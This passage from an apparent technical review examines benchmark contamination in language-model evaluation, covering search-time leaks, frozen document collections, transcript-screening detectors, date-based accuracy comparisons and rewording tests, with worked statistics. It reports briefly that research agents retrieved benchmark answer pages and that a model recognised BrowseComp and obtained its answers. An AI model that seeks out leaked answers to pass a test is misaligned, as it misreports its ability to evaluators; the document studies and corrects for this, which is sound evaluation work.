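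OracleProto, another project that filters results by date, had a lower leakage rate, with leaks in 137 of 10,000 retained results, or about 1.4%. The rate per result can be misleading because one leaked page is enough to spoil a question. If leaks occurred independently at that rate, a question with ten results would have a 13% chance of at least one leak, and a question with 100 results would have a 75% chance. Real leaks tend to cluster on certain questions, so the share of spoiled questions would be lower than these figures suggest, but testers should report that share alongside the rate per result.

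For other benchmarks, choosing the cutoff date is a problem. Han and colleagues set it to the day before each benchmark's release, which should remove copies of the questions but leaves the sources they were based on. The 2024 case report on accessory mitral valve tissue is older than the DiagnosisArena item, so it would pass this filter. An earlier cutoff would exclude the report, but also everything else doctors published after that date. Perplexity's filter also depends on the dates stored with each page, so it may let through pages without a date.

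### Frozen document collections

To make a frozen collection, the tester downloads a set of pages once and limits the model's search tool to them. Nobody can add the answers later, and every model searches the same material, so results from different years can be compared. The tester can also inspect the collection before the first run, which is impossible with the live web. A sensible inspection would search for the wording of every test item and for the documents the items are based on.

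A current search engine can leak the outcome of a forecasting question even when it returns only old pages. El Lahib and colleagues describe a forecasting benchmark from the company FutureSearch that stores pages from before each question's outcome. When a model searches, the system sends the query to today's Google and returns only the results that are also in the store. Google may now rank a once obscure article first because of what happened later, which gives the model a clue about the outcome. A tester can avoid this by ranking the stored pages with a separate search program.

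A good collection is hard to build. If it lacks the evidence for an item, the model cannot answer that item however well it searches. If it contains only the pages needed for the answers, the search is far too easy, so the builder must also include many irrelevant and half-relevant pages. Frozen collections also become less useful over time. El Lahib and colleagues point out that older ones are of limited use for today's models, whose training often covers the events in question.

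Test answers can leak even when the search is restricted to reputable sources. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. For 100 MedQA questions, which come from the American medical licensing exam, the paper found no page that contained both the question and its answer. For 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, the leakage rate was 78% according to the paper's main text and 65% according to its appendix. A frozen collection of medical journals would leak answers to DiagnosisArena in the same way, because it would contain the case reports behind the questions.

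### Reviewing transcripts

After the run, the tester looks for leaks that got past the filters. A large benchmark produces thousands of long transcripts, so a program or a second model normally screens them first, and people check what it flags.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* describes the most detailed detector of this kind, with a separate method for each of its three levels of leakage. For benchmark metadata, the detector looks for telltale web addresses, such as dataset pages, exam-preparation sites or addresses containing the benchmark's name. For the wording of the question, it finds the longest stretch of text that the question shares with a retrieved page and divides its length by the question's length. For the answer, it gives the question, the reference answer and the page to another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which must report a leak only if the page contains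 long verbatim passages of the question together with the correct answer.

The researchers used this detector on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose full transcripts they could read, with 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Any sign of leakage | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
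| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

The two middle columns differ so much because most of the signs are only suspicious web addresses. These alone are a weak guide to the score, since the agent did better on questions with such an address in four of the benchmarks and worse in the other two. A tester who counts every dataset link as a leak, as Han and colleagues did, therefore can't tell how many answers the model copied.

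Retrieving the answer clearly raised accuracy on MedMCQA. When the agent reached a page with the answer, its provisional answer was correct in 19% of cases, and one turn later it was correct in 79%. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because turns with no provisional answer counted as wrong.

On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the rest. Since 24.3% of the questions were leaked, the retrieved answers added about 2.5 points to the score, assuming the leaked questions were no easier than the others. Search as a whole added almost 15 points, so most of that gain had other causes, which may include leaks that the detector missed.

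The study's main claim is that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, the figure for HLE. This appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and on those without any sign of leakage, 20.8%. But the agent retrieved the answer for only three of the 149, which can account for at most two percentage points. The rest of the difference comes from questions with weaker signs of leakage, which may simply have been easier.

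Human reviewers checked the cases that the detector flagged as retrieved answers. On MedQA, its precision (the share of flagged cases that were real leaks) was about 95%. On Medbullets, where the reviewers read the first 160 questions in full, precision was 100% and recall (the share of real leaks that the detector flagged) was 83.3%.

Recall matters more to a tester who wants to know how many retrieved answers remain undetected, but it is also the less certain of the two figures. The detector reported only ten retrieved answers in all of Medbullets, so the 83.3% is based on at most twelve real cases. If it found ten of twelve, the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

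The detector also ignores any page that gives the answer without repeating the question word for word. This works for exam questions, which people copy verbatim onto flashcard sites. For a benchmark made from rewritten case reports, however, it would miss the original report, which is the page the tester most needs to find. For such a benchmark, the reviewing model should also be given the source document's title, if the builder knows it, and instructed to flag any page that describes the same patient.

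Commercial research agents are harder to review because they usually provide only the final report and a list of the pages they visited. The researchers downloaded those pages and compared them with the questions. Gemini Deep Research had visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score. This is why testers should report the leakage rate and the change in accuracy separately.

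The reviewing model added $221 to the $637 the researchers spent on running the agents. They limited the commercial agents to 200 questions in total because of the expense.

Anthropic used a similar procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read all the transcripts and flagged those in which Opus might have found an answer on a page about the benchmark. People then read every flagged transcript, and Anthropic marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. CAISI, the American testing centre, also has models review the transcripts and people validate their findings.

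People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but to find leaks the model missed, they also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. If they read 100 of these and find no leak, up to about 3% of the passed transcripts could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic's later corrections show that its first review missed cases. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an improved detector over the HLE transcripts, found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In March it did the same for BrowseComp, where the model had sometimes recognised the test and obtained its answers. For the version in which several copies of the model work together, the detector flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic added the leaking pages to the blocklist and ran those questions again. The model still answered eight of them correctly, so the score fell by three questions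 out of 1,266, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, as Qin and colleagues did with leaked items, the score would have been 85.9%. Anthropic used that harsher rule for the single-agent version of the same test, where the new detector found three more cases and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The two published scores were therefore calculated under different rules, although this makes little difference with so few cases.

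In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again included the HLE blocklist as an appendix. The card still covers HLE under agentic search but has no section on BrowseComp. Readers comparing such reports need the number of flagged and confirmed cases and the re-grading rule as much as the blocklist, because two testers with the same list can otherwise arrive at different scores.

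### Search leaks and memory on BrowseComp

Pang and colleagues measured both routes to an answer on BrowseComp. For search-time leakage, they tested five openly available models that do well on the benchmark. A program flagged queries and page requests aimed at benchmark sites, and a second model then checked whether the retrieved text closely matched the question. The researchers compared accuracy before and after filtering web pages and restricting the agents' access to local files.

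| Model | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, before | Accuracy on those runs, after | Overall accuracy, before | Overall accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
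| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |

The overall loss ranges from 0.1 to 5.1 points, and a higher leakage rate does not always mean a larger loss. Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less, because it could answer most of the affected questions without the leaks. Agents-A1 had the most leaks and failed on about half of its affected questions once the filters were in place.

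Leakage also changed the ranking. Agents-A1 was ahead of Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%, but fell behind it when the filters were applied. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B themselves, so they had an interest in the result, and they give no leakage rate for their own model. They have released the filter and their data, so others can repeat the comparison. They are also inconsistent about what the leakage rate measures, describing it in one place as confirmed leaks and in another as attempts to reach benchmark material.

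To test whether models could answer from memory, Pang and colleagues asked them the BrowseComp questions in a closed-book run with a single reply. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them correctly. Open-weight models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much weaker model, averaged 1.5%.

Some of the 28% may come from BrowseComp questions and answers in the training data, but a model with very broad knowledge can also work out some of the answers legitimately, so the figure is not a measure of training leakage. Pang and colleagues attribute the result to the growing breadth of what models know. In either case, those questions no longer test what BrowseComp was built to test, which is a long search for something unknown. A model that can already guess the answer needs only a quick search to confirm it.

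A tester can find the affected questions by first testing each model without search, and then report accuracy separately for the questions it could not answer from memory. These questions will be harder on average and will differ between models, so the separate score is more useful for judging how much a model gains from searching than for ranking models.

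## Comparing accuracy by publication date

A model cannot have memorised a case report published after its developer collected the training data. If leakage raises the model's score, it should therefore do better on items published before its training cutoff than on equally hard items published later. This comparison is the simplest form of the accuracy-fluctuation screen and requires only a publication date for every item and a training cutoff for every model.

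Programming contests provided some early examples, because their problems are usually new on the day of the contest. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) reported that, in one group of problems, the coding model DeepSeek-Coder solved 32.7% of those from before March 2023 but only 9.0% of those from after it. For *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the model's developers collected 180 problems from the contest site LeetCode, dated July 2023 to January 2024, hoping they would be too recent to have leaked. Both DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4-Turbo did better on the July and August contests than on later ones, and the developers warned other researchers about possible contamination.

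*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a standing benchmark. It contains 511 problems from three contest sites, each labelled with its contest date, so that testers can score a model using only problems newer than its cutoff. On LeetCode problems, DeepSeek's model did much worse on those published from September 2023, the month of its release, and GPT-4o did much worse on those from November 2023, around its cutoff. These separate drops are better evidence of leakage than a general decline would be, because if the contests had become harder in September, both models' scores should have fallen then.

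### Running the comparison

The tester runs the model closed-book, since a search could supply answers in both groups. The steps are:

1. Date each item by the first public appearance of the material behind it, not by the day someone wrote the question.
2. Look up each model's training data cutoff, and note whether the developer published it or someone else inferred it.
3. Sort the items into "before" and "after" separately for each model, and set aside those from the month or so around the cutoff.
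4. Calculate the smallest gap that groups of this size could reliably reveal.
5. Run the model and calculate its accuracy in each group, and the difference with a 95% interval.
6. Check that the two groups are equally hard.

For the last step, Jain and colleagues could use the contest sites' difficulty ratings, which let a tester compare problems of similar difficulty. Case reports have no such ratings. A benchmark builder could match the reports by journal, specialty and length, or ask doctors to rate the difficulty of a sample without seeing the publication dates.

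### Dating the items and the models

Publication dates need careful checking, as Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) show in *BioStudyBench*. Their benchmark has 25 data-analysis tasks based on biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. They dated each study by its earliest preprint, online or print publication, and dropped 95 candidates because a preprint had come out earlier. They also found that databases may enter 1 January when they lack the exact day and month, which can make a September study appear to predate a spring cutoff.

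They chose July as the starting point because the latest cutoff among their eight models was June 2026.

| Model | Cutoff reported by the developer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 |

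A single split by calendar year doesn't work for every model, because a case report from February 2026 was published before the cutoffs of the first four models and after those of the last four.

Some developers publish no cutoff. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, marks each cutoff as disclosed or inferred. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it uses the release date and an earlier technical report to infer a cutoff no later than October 2024. For Claude models, it lists the reliable knowledge cutoff, but a leakage check needs the training data cutoff. Jain and colleagues use the release date when no cutoff is available. This is safer, provided the company doesn't later update the model under the same name, but it discards several months of items that may well have been clean.

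Even if a model's reported cutoff is correct, its accuracy on leaked material may decline gradually with publication date instead of dropping at the cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) tested which version of a changing document, such as a Wikipedia article, a model predicted best. That version was often older than the reported cutoff suggested, partly because new web crawls contain many old copies. A model's training data may therefore contain little from the last months before its cutoff and much more from earlier years, because people have had longer to copy and discuss older material.

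Errors in the dates usually make leakage harder to detect. In the 600-question example, the model scored 51% before the cutoff and 40% after it. Suppose the real cutoff was later than the builder thought, so half of the "after" items were published before it and had leaked at the same rate as the earlier ones. The model would then score 45.5% on the "after" group, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 5.5.

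### The flat curve in DiagnosisArena

Zhu and colleagues used publication dates to check their diagnostic benchmark for leakage, in two stages. The pilot used 690 journal entries from 2022 to 2024, about 200 a year, and left out 2025 because it had too few. Accuracy stayed roughly level over the three years for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers concluded that there was no leakage or that its effect was negligible. Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on the 2024 cases, and they suspected that its training data included older cases.

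They then plotted accuracy on the finished benchmark by year of publication. The curves were more irregular than in the pilot, but Zhu and colleagues reported "no significant fluctuations" over a decade. They took this as evidence that leakage had not distorted the results, and they state in their introduction that leaked cases are exceedingly rare. The comparison is not enough to support so strong a conclusion.

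Some models had no cases that were clearly newer than their training data. Zhu and colleagues say they compared cases from before and after the training cutoff, but they sorted the cases by calendar year. This works well enough for GPT-4o, because its cutoff was in autumn 2023, before the 2024 cases. DeepSeek, however, released V3 on 26 December 2024, and R1 is built on V3. Going by release date, practically every case in the pilot could have been in the training data of both models. If they had memorised a similar share of the cases from each year, their accuracy curves would be just as flat as if they had memorised none.

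Filtering the benchmark also causes a problem for the second stage. Zhu and colleagues discarded the cases that Baichuan-M1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o solved, and a model is most likely to solve cases it has memorised.

In the 600-question example, such a filter could drop every item that the model solves at least once in two independent attempts. A leaked item would survive with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%, and a clean one with a probability of 0.6², or 36%. Of the 300 older items, about 86 clean ones and practically none of the 60 leaked ones would remain. Of the 300 newer items, 108 would remain. Accuracy would no longer differ between the two groups, because nearly all the remaining items are clean.

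This is a good sign for testing the model used for filtering on the finished benchmark, since the leaked items are gone. But the flat curve can't show how much that model had memorised, and a different model may have memorised reports that the filter left in. The evidence of the first model's memorisation is now among the discarded items. In the example, the filter removes 71% of the older items but only 64% of the newer ones, so a builder who filters this way should also compare the discard rates by year.

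The filter also leaves little room for accuracy to drop on newer cases. DeepSeek-V3 solves only about 4% of the finished benchmark.

The dip in Baichuan-M1's accuracy is weak evidence of a leak. If each of the six models named in the pilot had a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one showing an apparent change (1 − 0.95⁶). The evidence is somewhat stronger because the other five models stayed level on the same cases, and harder cases in 2024 should have affected them too. Zhu and colleagues treat this slight dip as a possible leak but larger irregularities in the finished benchmark as noise, and they don't say how large a change would have counted as a sign of a leak.

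The curves from May 2025 don't apply to the models in use now. Every model in the table of cutoffs above has a cutoff later than the newest case in the pilot, so none has a clean group among those cases. Zhu and colleagues have also released the benchmark, and a model trained on the released file could reproduce the answers to cases from every year equally well.

### How large a gap the screen can detect

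The minimum detectable difference between two groups with n₁ and n₂ items and accuracies p₁ and p₂ is approximately:

2.8 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The square root is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for an 80% detection rate.

With 200 cases a year and an accuracy of 20%, the difference between two years has a standard error of 4 points, and the minimum detectable difference is 11.2 points. The pilot in DiagnosisArena could therefore easily have missed a drop from 25% to 20%. If a model solves 95% of leaked cases and 20% of clean ones, about 16% of the cases from one year would have to leak before a comparison with a clean year could reliably detect the leakage. Combining 2022 and 2023 into one group would lower the detectable difference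 only to just under 10 points. The finished benchmark has more cases, but they are spread over about ten years, so a comparison of two typical years would have roughly 110 cases on each side and a detectable difference of 15 points.

In the 600-question example, the standard error is about 4 points and the minimum detectable difference is just over 11, so the true gap of 11 points is right at the limit of detection. A builder who observed exactly 51% and 40% would get a 95% interval from about 3 to 19 points, which excludes zero but is consistent with either a small leak or a very large one. With the same true gap, just over a fifth of repetitions would produce no significant result.

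Leaks soon become undetectable as they get smaller. The next table varies only the share of the earlier items that leaked. Accuracy is still 95% on leaked items and 40% on clean ones.

| Earlier items that leaked | Expected gap | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 points | about 320 |
| 10% | 5.5 points | about 1,300 |
| 5% | 2.75 points | about 5,000 |
| 2% | 1.1 points | about 31,000 |

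Halving the size of a leak quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. With 300 items in each group, a 5% leak would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. Few benchmark builders can write 5,000 expert questions from sources newer than a model's cutoff. Li and colleagues, for example, started with 404,019 PubMed records and ended up with 25 tasks.

They left out the earlier group and used only studies from after every model's cutoff. This avoids the comparison and most of the leakage until new models have cutoffs later than September 2026, although a reported cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model saw no later data.

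### Null results

Papers often report a non-significant difference as reassurance. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 594 word puzzles from a weekly American radio programme. They thought models had quite likely trained on the programme's transcripts, which contain the answers. To see whether this mattered, they compared each model's accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no significant difference (p = 0.129).

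The later group must have been small, since the programme sets one puzzle a week. Three months would supply 13 puzzles, and with only 13 in the later group and an accuracy of 40%, the minimum detectable difference is 38 percentage points. Wu and colleagues ran their test across models, and the reported values correspond to a comparison of nine models. Testing more models does not make up for having few puzzles, because every model answers the same puzzles. Two or three unusually easy puzzles in the later group would raise every model's score and could hide a leak.

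In *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning*, Hou, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a system that separates unrelated code changes. They compared its accuracy on the original test data with its accuracy on 300 sets of changes made after the release of DeepSeek-V3, the model the system used.

| Programming language | Method | Original data | After the release |
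|---|---|---|---|
| C# | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 60% | 57% |
| C# | Full system | 72% | 70% |
| Java | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 59% | 55% |
| Java | Full system | 69% | 66% |

Hou and colleagues write that these results confirm that the performance comes from reasoning and not from memory, but the results only rule out a large effect of memory and are compatible with a modest one. All four differences are in the direction leakage would produce, though they are small enough to be chance and are not independent, because the two methods share the same test data.

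Averaging over several years can also hide a sudden drop in accuracy. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, looks for such a "cliff" in the results of six models. For each year, it plots the average accuracy on all problems from that year onwards, and it finds only gradual changes. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems from each year between 2019 and 2023, and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, with equally many problems per year. The plotted values would be 54%, 53%, 52%, 50%, 47%, 40% and 40%. The 20-point drop would look like a slow decline, with no step larger than 7 points. Plotting each year separately would avoid this, but the values would be noisier.

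*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in GPT-4.1's accuracy between periods it might have known about from training and later ones. The model had at least one successful forecast in 74.4% of the earlier periods and 72.8% of the later ones, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to +8.5). The researchers note that the two sets of periods also differ in the number of papers available and perhaps in difficulty, so even this interval doesn't set a limit on the effect of leakage. They decline to call their benchmark free of contamination.

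### A positive result

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to estimate the probability of 208 prediction-market statements that had since been settled as true or false. Eleven of the models had cutoffs late enough for some outcomes to be in their training data. All eleven were more accurate on statements settled before their cutoff, by 5 to 26 points, which is the pattern the screen is designed to detect. The table shows five of these models, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the group sizes.

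| Model | Accuracy before the cutoff (items) | Accuracy after it (items) | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.8% (27) | 51.4% (181) | 26 | 9 to 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9% (156) | 44.2% (52) | 26 | 10 to 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 74.7% (91) | 54.5% (112) | 20 | 7 to 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% (155) | 50.0% (50) | 15 | −1 to 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63.0% (27) | 58.0% (181) | 5 | −15 to 25 |

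The interval calculated this way excludes zero for six of the eleven. Shifting all cutoffs by a month in either direction hardly changed the average gap of about 17 points, so small errors in the cutoff dates do not explain the gap.

Harder questions in the later period might also explain a drop in accuracy, but Douven's data allow a partial check. Five small models run on a local computer mostly had early training cutoffs, so they could have memorised few of the outcomes. Their averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.345 on all 208 statements and 0.340 on the 94 settled after every model's cutoff, so the later statements were evidently no harder for them. The averaged forecasts of the ten larger models got worse, from 0.254 on all statements to 0.312 on the later ones, and their advantage over the small models shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%.

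### Recency and guessing

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a model can produce such a gap without having memorised any answers. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median date, as if that were the cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half.

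Their explanation is that a model knows most about the world shortly before its cutoff, and that this knowledge becomes less useful as events move on. A question settled one month after the cutoff is therefore easier for it than one settled a year later. This affects questions about current events most. Diagnosis depends less on recent events, but new diseases, drugs and tests could still make newer case reports harder for an older model.

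Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from differences in accuracy that would exist without it, however many items the tester has. The observed accuracy before the cutoff is the sum of two unknowns, the accuracy the model would have had without leakage and the amount leakage added. Accuracy after the cutoff shows the leakage-free level for the newer items, but that level may have been different for the older ones. In the 600-question example, the 51% before the cutoff is consistent with leakage adding anywhere from 0 to 51 points. The estimate of 11 points depends entirely on the assumption that the model would otherwise have scored 40% in both groups. For the same reason, a flat curve doesn't prove that a test is clean, since leakage on the older items may have made up for their greater difficulty.

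High accuracy after the cutoff can be equally misleading. Before choosing its tasks, *BioStudyBench* gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after the model's cutoff. The model reported not knowing 85% of the findings. When a paper had found an effect that the model reported not knowing, it still predicted the direction and significance correctly in 81% of cases. When papers had found no effect, it was right only 16% of the time, because it usually predicted one. A benchmark builder who saw only the high overall accuracy might suspect leakage. If the newer papers included more null findings, accuracy would drop for a reason unrelated to memory.

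### Using a jump or a control model

Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to separate memorisation from the effect of recency, both of which need outside information. The first is to look for an abrupt change in accuracy exactly at a known training cutoff. Recency should change accuracy smoothly from month to month, whereas memorised answers stop at the cutoff. This test needs many items close to the cutoff, where training data may be thin, so the absence of an abrupt change doesn't rule out leakage on older items.

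The other is to run a control model whose own cutoff is earlier than all the items. If its accuracy also changes between the two groups, memory cannot be the reason, and the tester subtracts that change:

leakage effect = (before − after, tested model) − (before − after, control model)

In the early programming results, DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy fell by 23.7 points after March 2023, while CodeLlama's fell by 5.8 points, from 10.3% to 4.5%. If CodeLlama was unaffected by leakage, the leakage effect would be the difference, 17.9 points. But nobody has established that it was unaffected, and a model that starts at 10.3% cannot fall by more than 10.3 points, however hard the later problems are. Zhang and Stadie warn that a control this weak makes leakage look larger than it is. The small models in Douven's study have the same weakness, because their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 they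 would have got by always answering 50%.

To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained pairs of models that differed only in deliberately planted leaked material. The methods detected the planted leakage and found none on clean questions. Zhang and Stadie then applied the methods to commercial and other leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models had failed the simple before-and-after comparison, but the methods found no significant leakage in them at the cutoffs tested.

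Researchers who train their own models can run a stronger test. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) tests a series of models, trained on web pages from successive years, on the same items. Item difficulty then cancels out, and the training dates are known. If copies of a benchmark had entered the web data after its release, the models trained on later years should have assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers than the general trend predicts. For five benchmarks released between 2018 and 2021, the probabilities were very slightly lower than the trend predicts. This is good evidence about those models and that data, but developers of commercial models rarely offer such a series.

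### Leakage and rankings

A tester can also sort the models instead of the items. For a single benchmark, models with cutoffs after its release form the exposed group, and models with earlier cutoffs form the clean group. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that this comparison often cannot identify leakage. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no clean model, because nearly all the models were newer than the benchmarks.

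A larger set of 69 models did not solve the problem, because the few clean models were old and weak. Xiao and Cheng estimated how much exposure helped on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after adjusting for each model's general ability. The estimate was +1.724 when they weighted all items equally, which would suggest a strong benefit, but −0.777 when they gave more weight to items with more precise estimates, which would suggest harm. They got a stable estimate (+0.248) only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, because both groups then contained models of similar ability.

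One study compared 47 public models on original and reworded versions of the same questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved by more than three places. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed signs of unusual leakage when compared with two separate references. These results do not rule out leakage, because if all models have memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all their scores rise and the order stays the same.

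Douven's rankings were much less stable. The correlation between the rankings on all 208 statements and on the 94 clean ones was only 0.532, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Douven's models had cutoffs from March 2023 to August 2025, so the training data could have included most of the outcomes for some models and none for others. Uneven leakage of this kind changes rankings, but part of the reshuffling is probably chance, because 94 statements are too few to rank 15 models reliably. Xiao and Cheng compared two wordings of 3,691 questions, but their models date from around 2024 and earlier. They caution that their method can miss leakage in newer reasoning models, whose later training may hide memorisation.

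## Comparing accuracy on reworded questions and repeated runs

A date comparison needs items published after the model's cutoff, and a benchmark built from older material may have none. Two other screens work with items of any age. In a rewording test, the tester changes the wording, the numbers or the order of the answer options and checks whether accuracy falls. In a repeated-run test, they give the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers differ.

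A model may have relied on memorised text if its score drops sharply after small changes to the questions. In repeated runs, the warning sign is instead too little variation. A model that writes almost the same answer fifty times, even under settings that encourage variety, may be reciting. Neither test works well on a model that has learned what an item contains but not its exact words.

| Model | Accuracy after rewording | Text of repeated answers |
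|---|---|---|
| Has the skill and never saw the item | About the same | Varies |
| Recites the item word for word | Falls | Nearly identical |
| Learned the item but not its wording | About the same | Varies |

### Setting up a rewording test

The steps are:

1. Choose the items and write all the new versions before running any model.
2. Check that each new version keeps the facts the answer depends on and is no harder than the original.
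3. Write some control items that have never been public, and reword them in the same way.
4. Run every version closed-book under the same settings, and leave the model enough room to finish its answers.
5. Compare the versions item by item, and subtract any change that also appears in the control items.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran a careful version of this test on 200 items from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A language model wrote two new versions of each item. A script then checked that the numbers and the answer were unchanged and, for ARC, that the options were also unchanged and the question was worded differently. Twelve ARC versions were too close to the original and had to be rewritten. Opoku and Banahene read only part of the material themselves and finished after the results were in, so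 some versions may still be harder than the originals.

The control items are needed because rewriting alone can lower accuracy. Opoku and Banahene cite a comparison on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in which models that had not trained on the test scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases. In one of their own runs, two models scored 8.8 points lower on rewrites of 40 private science questions than on the originals. Nobody could have trained on those questions, so a tester without controls might have reported a leak that did not exist.

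Answer length can also cause a false alarm. The researchers first limited answers to 320 tokens (words or parts of words), which cut off 30% of the mathematics answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B. With a higher limit, its score rose from 71% to 93%. If rewording a question leads a model to write longer answers, a tight limit will cut more of them off, and the drop in accuracy will look like a sign that the model had memorized the original wording.

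Comparing the two wordings item by item makes the test more precise. Suppose a model answers 30 of 200 items correctly only in the original wording and 18 only in the new one. The gap is 12 items, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error is roughly √(30 + 18)/200, or 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13. Treating the two versions as separate groups with accuracies near 50% would give a standard error of 5 points.

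Opoku and Banahene tested five small open-weight models this way. The gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. With 200 items, the simple comparison would detect a ten-point advantage for the original wording at least 95% of the time, but a five-point advantage on GSM8K only about half the time. Their formal rule for declaring a leak also had to allow for uncertainty about the control items, and they had written only 60 of these for GSM8K and 40 for ARC. The rule would detect a ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K tests and 11% of ARC tests. They now recommend at least as many controls as test items.

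### Rewording without controls

*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard the results are to interpret without such controls. The models answered questions about long documents they were given, and GPT-4o rephrased the questions without changing their meaning. On one benchmark, 2WikiMQA, accuracy fell from 83% to 50% for Qwen3-8B, stayed at 72% for GPT-4o and rose from 63% to 80% for Phi-4.

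Fang and colleagues take the falls as a sign of memorisation, but memorisation cannot explain a rise of 17 points. The new questions were also not harder for every model. The scoring may be one cause, because it accepted only exact matches to the reference answer. If a new wording prompts the model to reply with a full sentence instead of a name, a correct answer is marked wrong. Shifts of this size in both directions suggest that a fall on its own is weak evidence of a leak.

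### Leaks that survive rewording

A small gap can be just as misleading. To find out what their test would miss, Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked 100 of the ARC questions to a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, by training it on them with the text of the correct answers. They kept the other 100 out of the training data.

| Version of the question | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items | Effect of the leak |
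|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 46% → 100% | 40% → 45% | +49 points |
| Rewritten question, same options | 42% → 98% | 40% → 45% | +51 points |
| Rewritten question and options | 38% → 60% | 41% → 40% | +24 points |

The effect is the gain on the leaked items minus the gain on the others, so it excludes any general benefit of the extra training. A rewording test, which compares the first two rows, would show a gap of −2 points (95% interval from −11 to +7) for a model whose score the leak had raised by 49 points.

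The model had learned the text of the correct option, which stayed the same when the researchers reworded only the question. Rewording the options as well reduced the effect to an average of about 20 points over four training runs. When the researchers repeated the training without the leaked items, all three effects were within 2 points of zero, so the training procedure alone did not produce them.

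Reordering the options also misses some memorisation. It exposes a model that has memorised "the answer is C", but not one that has memorised what option C says.

Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 GSM8K items to each of four small models and trained each model four times. These mathematics questions have no options to memorise, but much of the leak's effect remained with them too.

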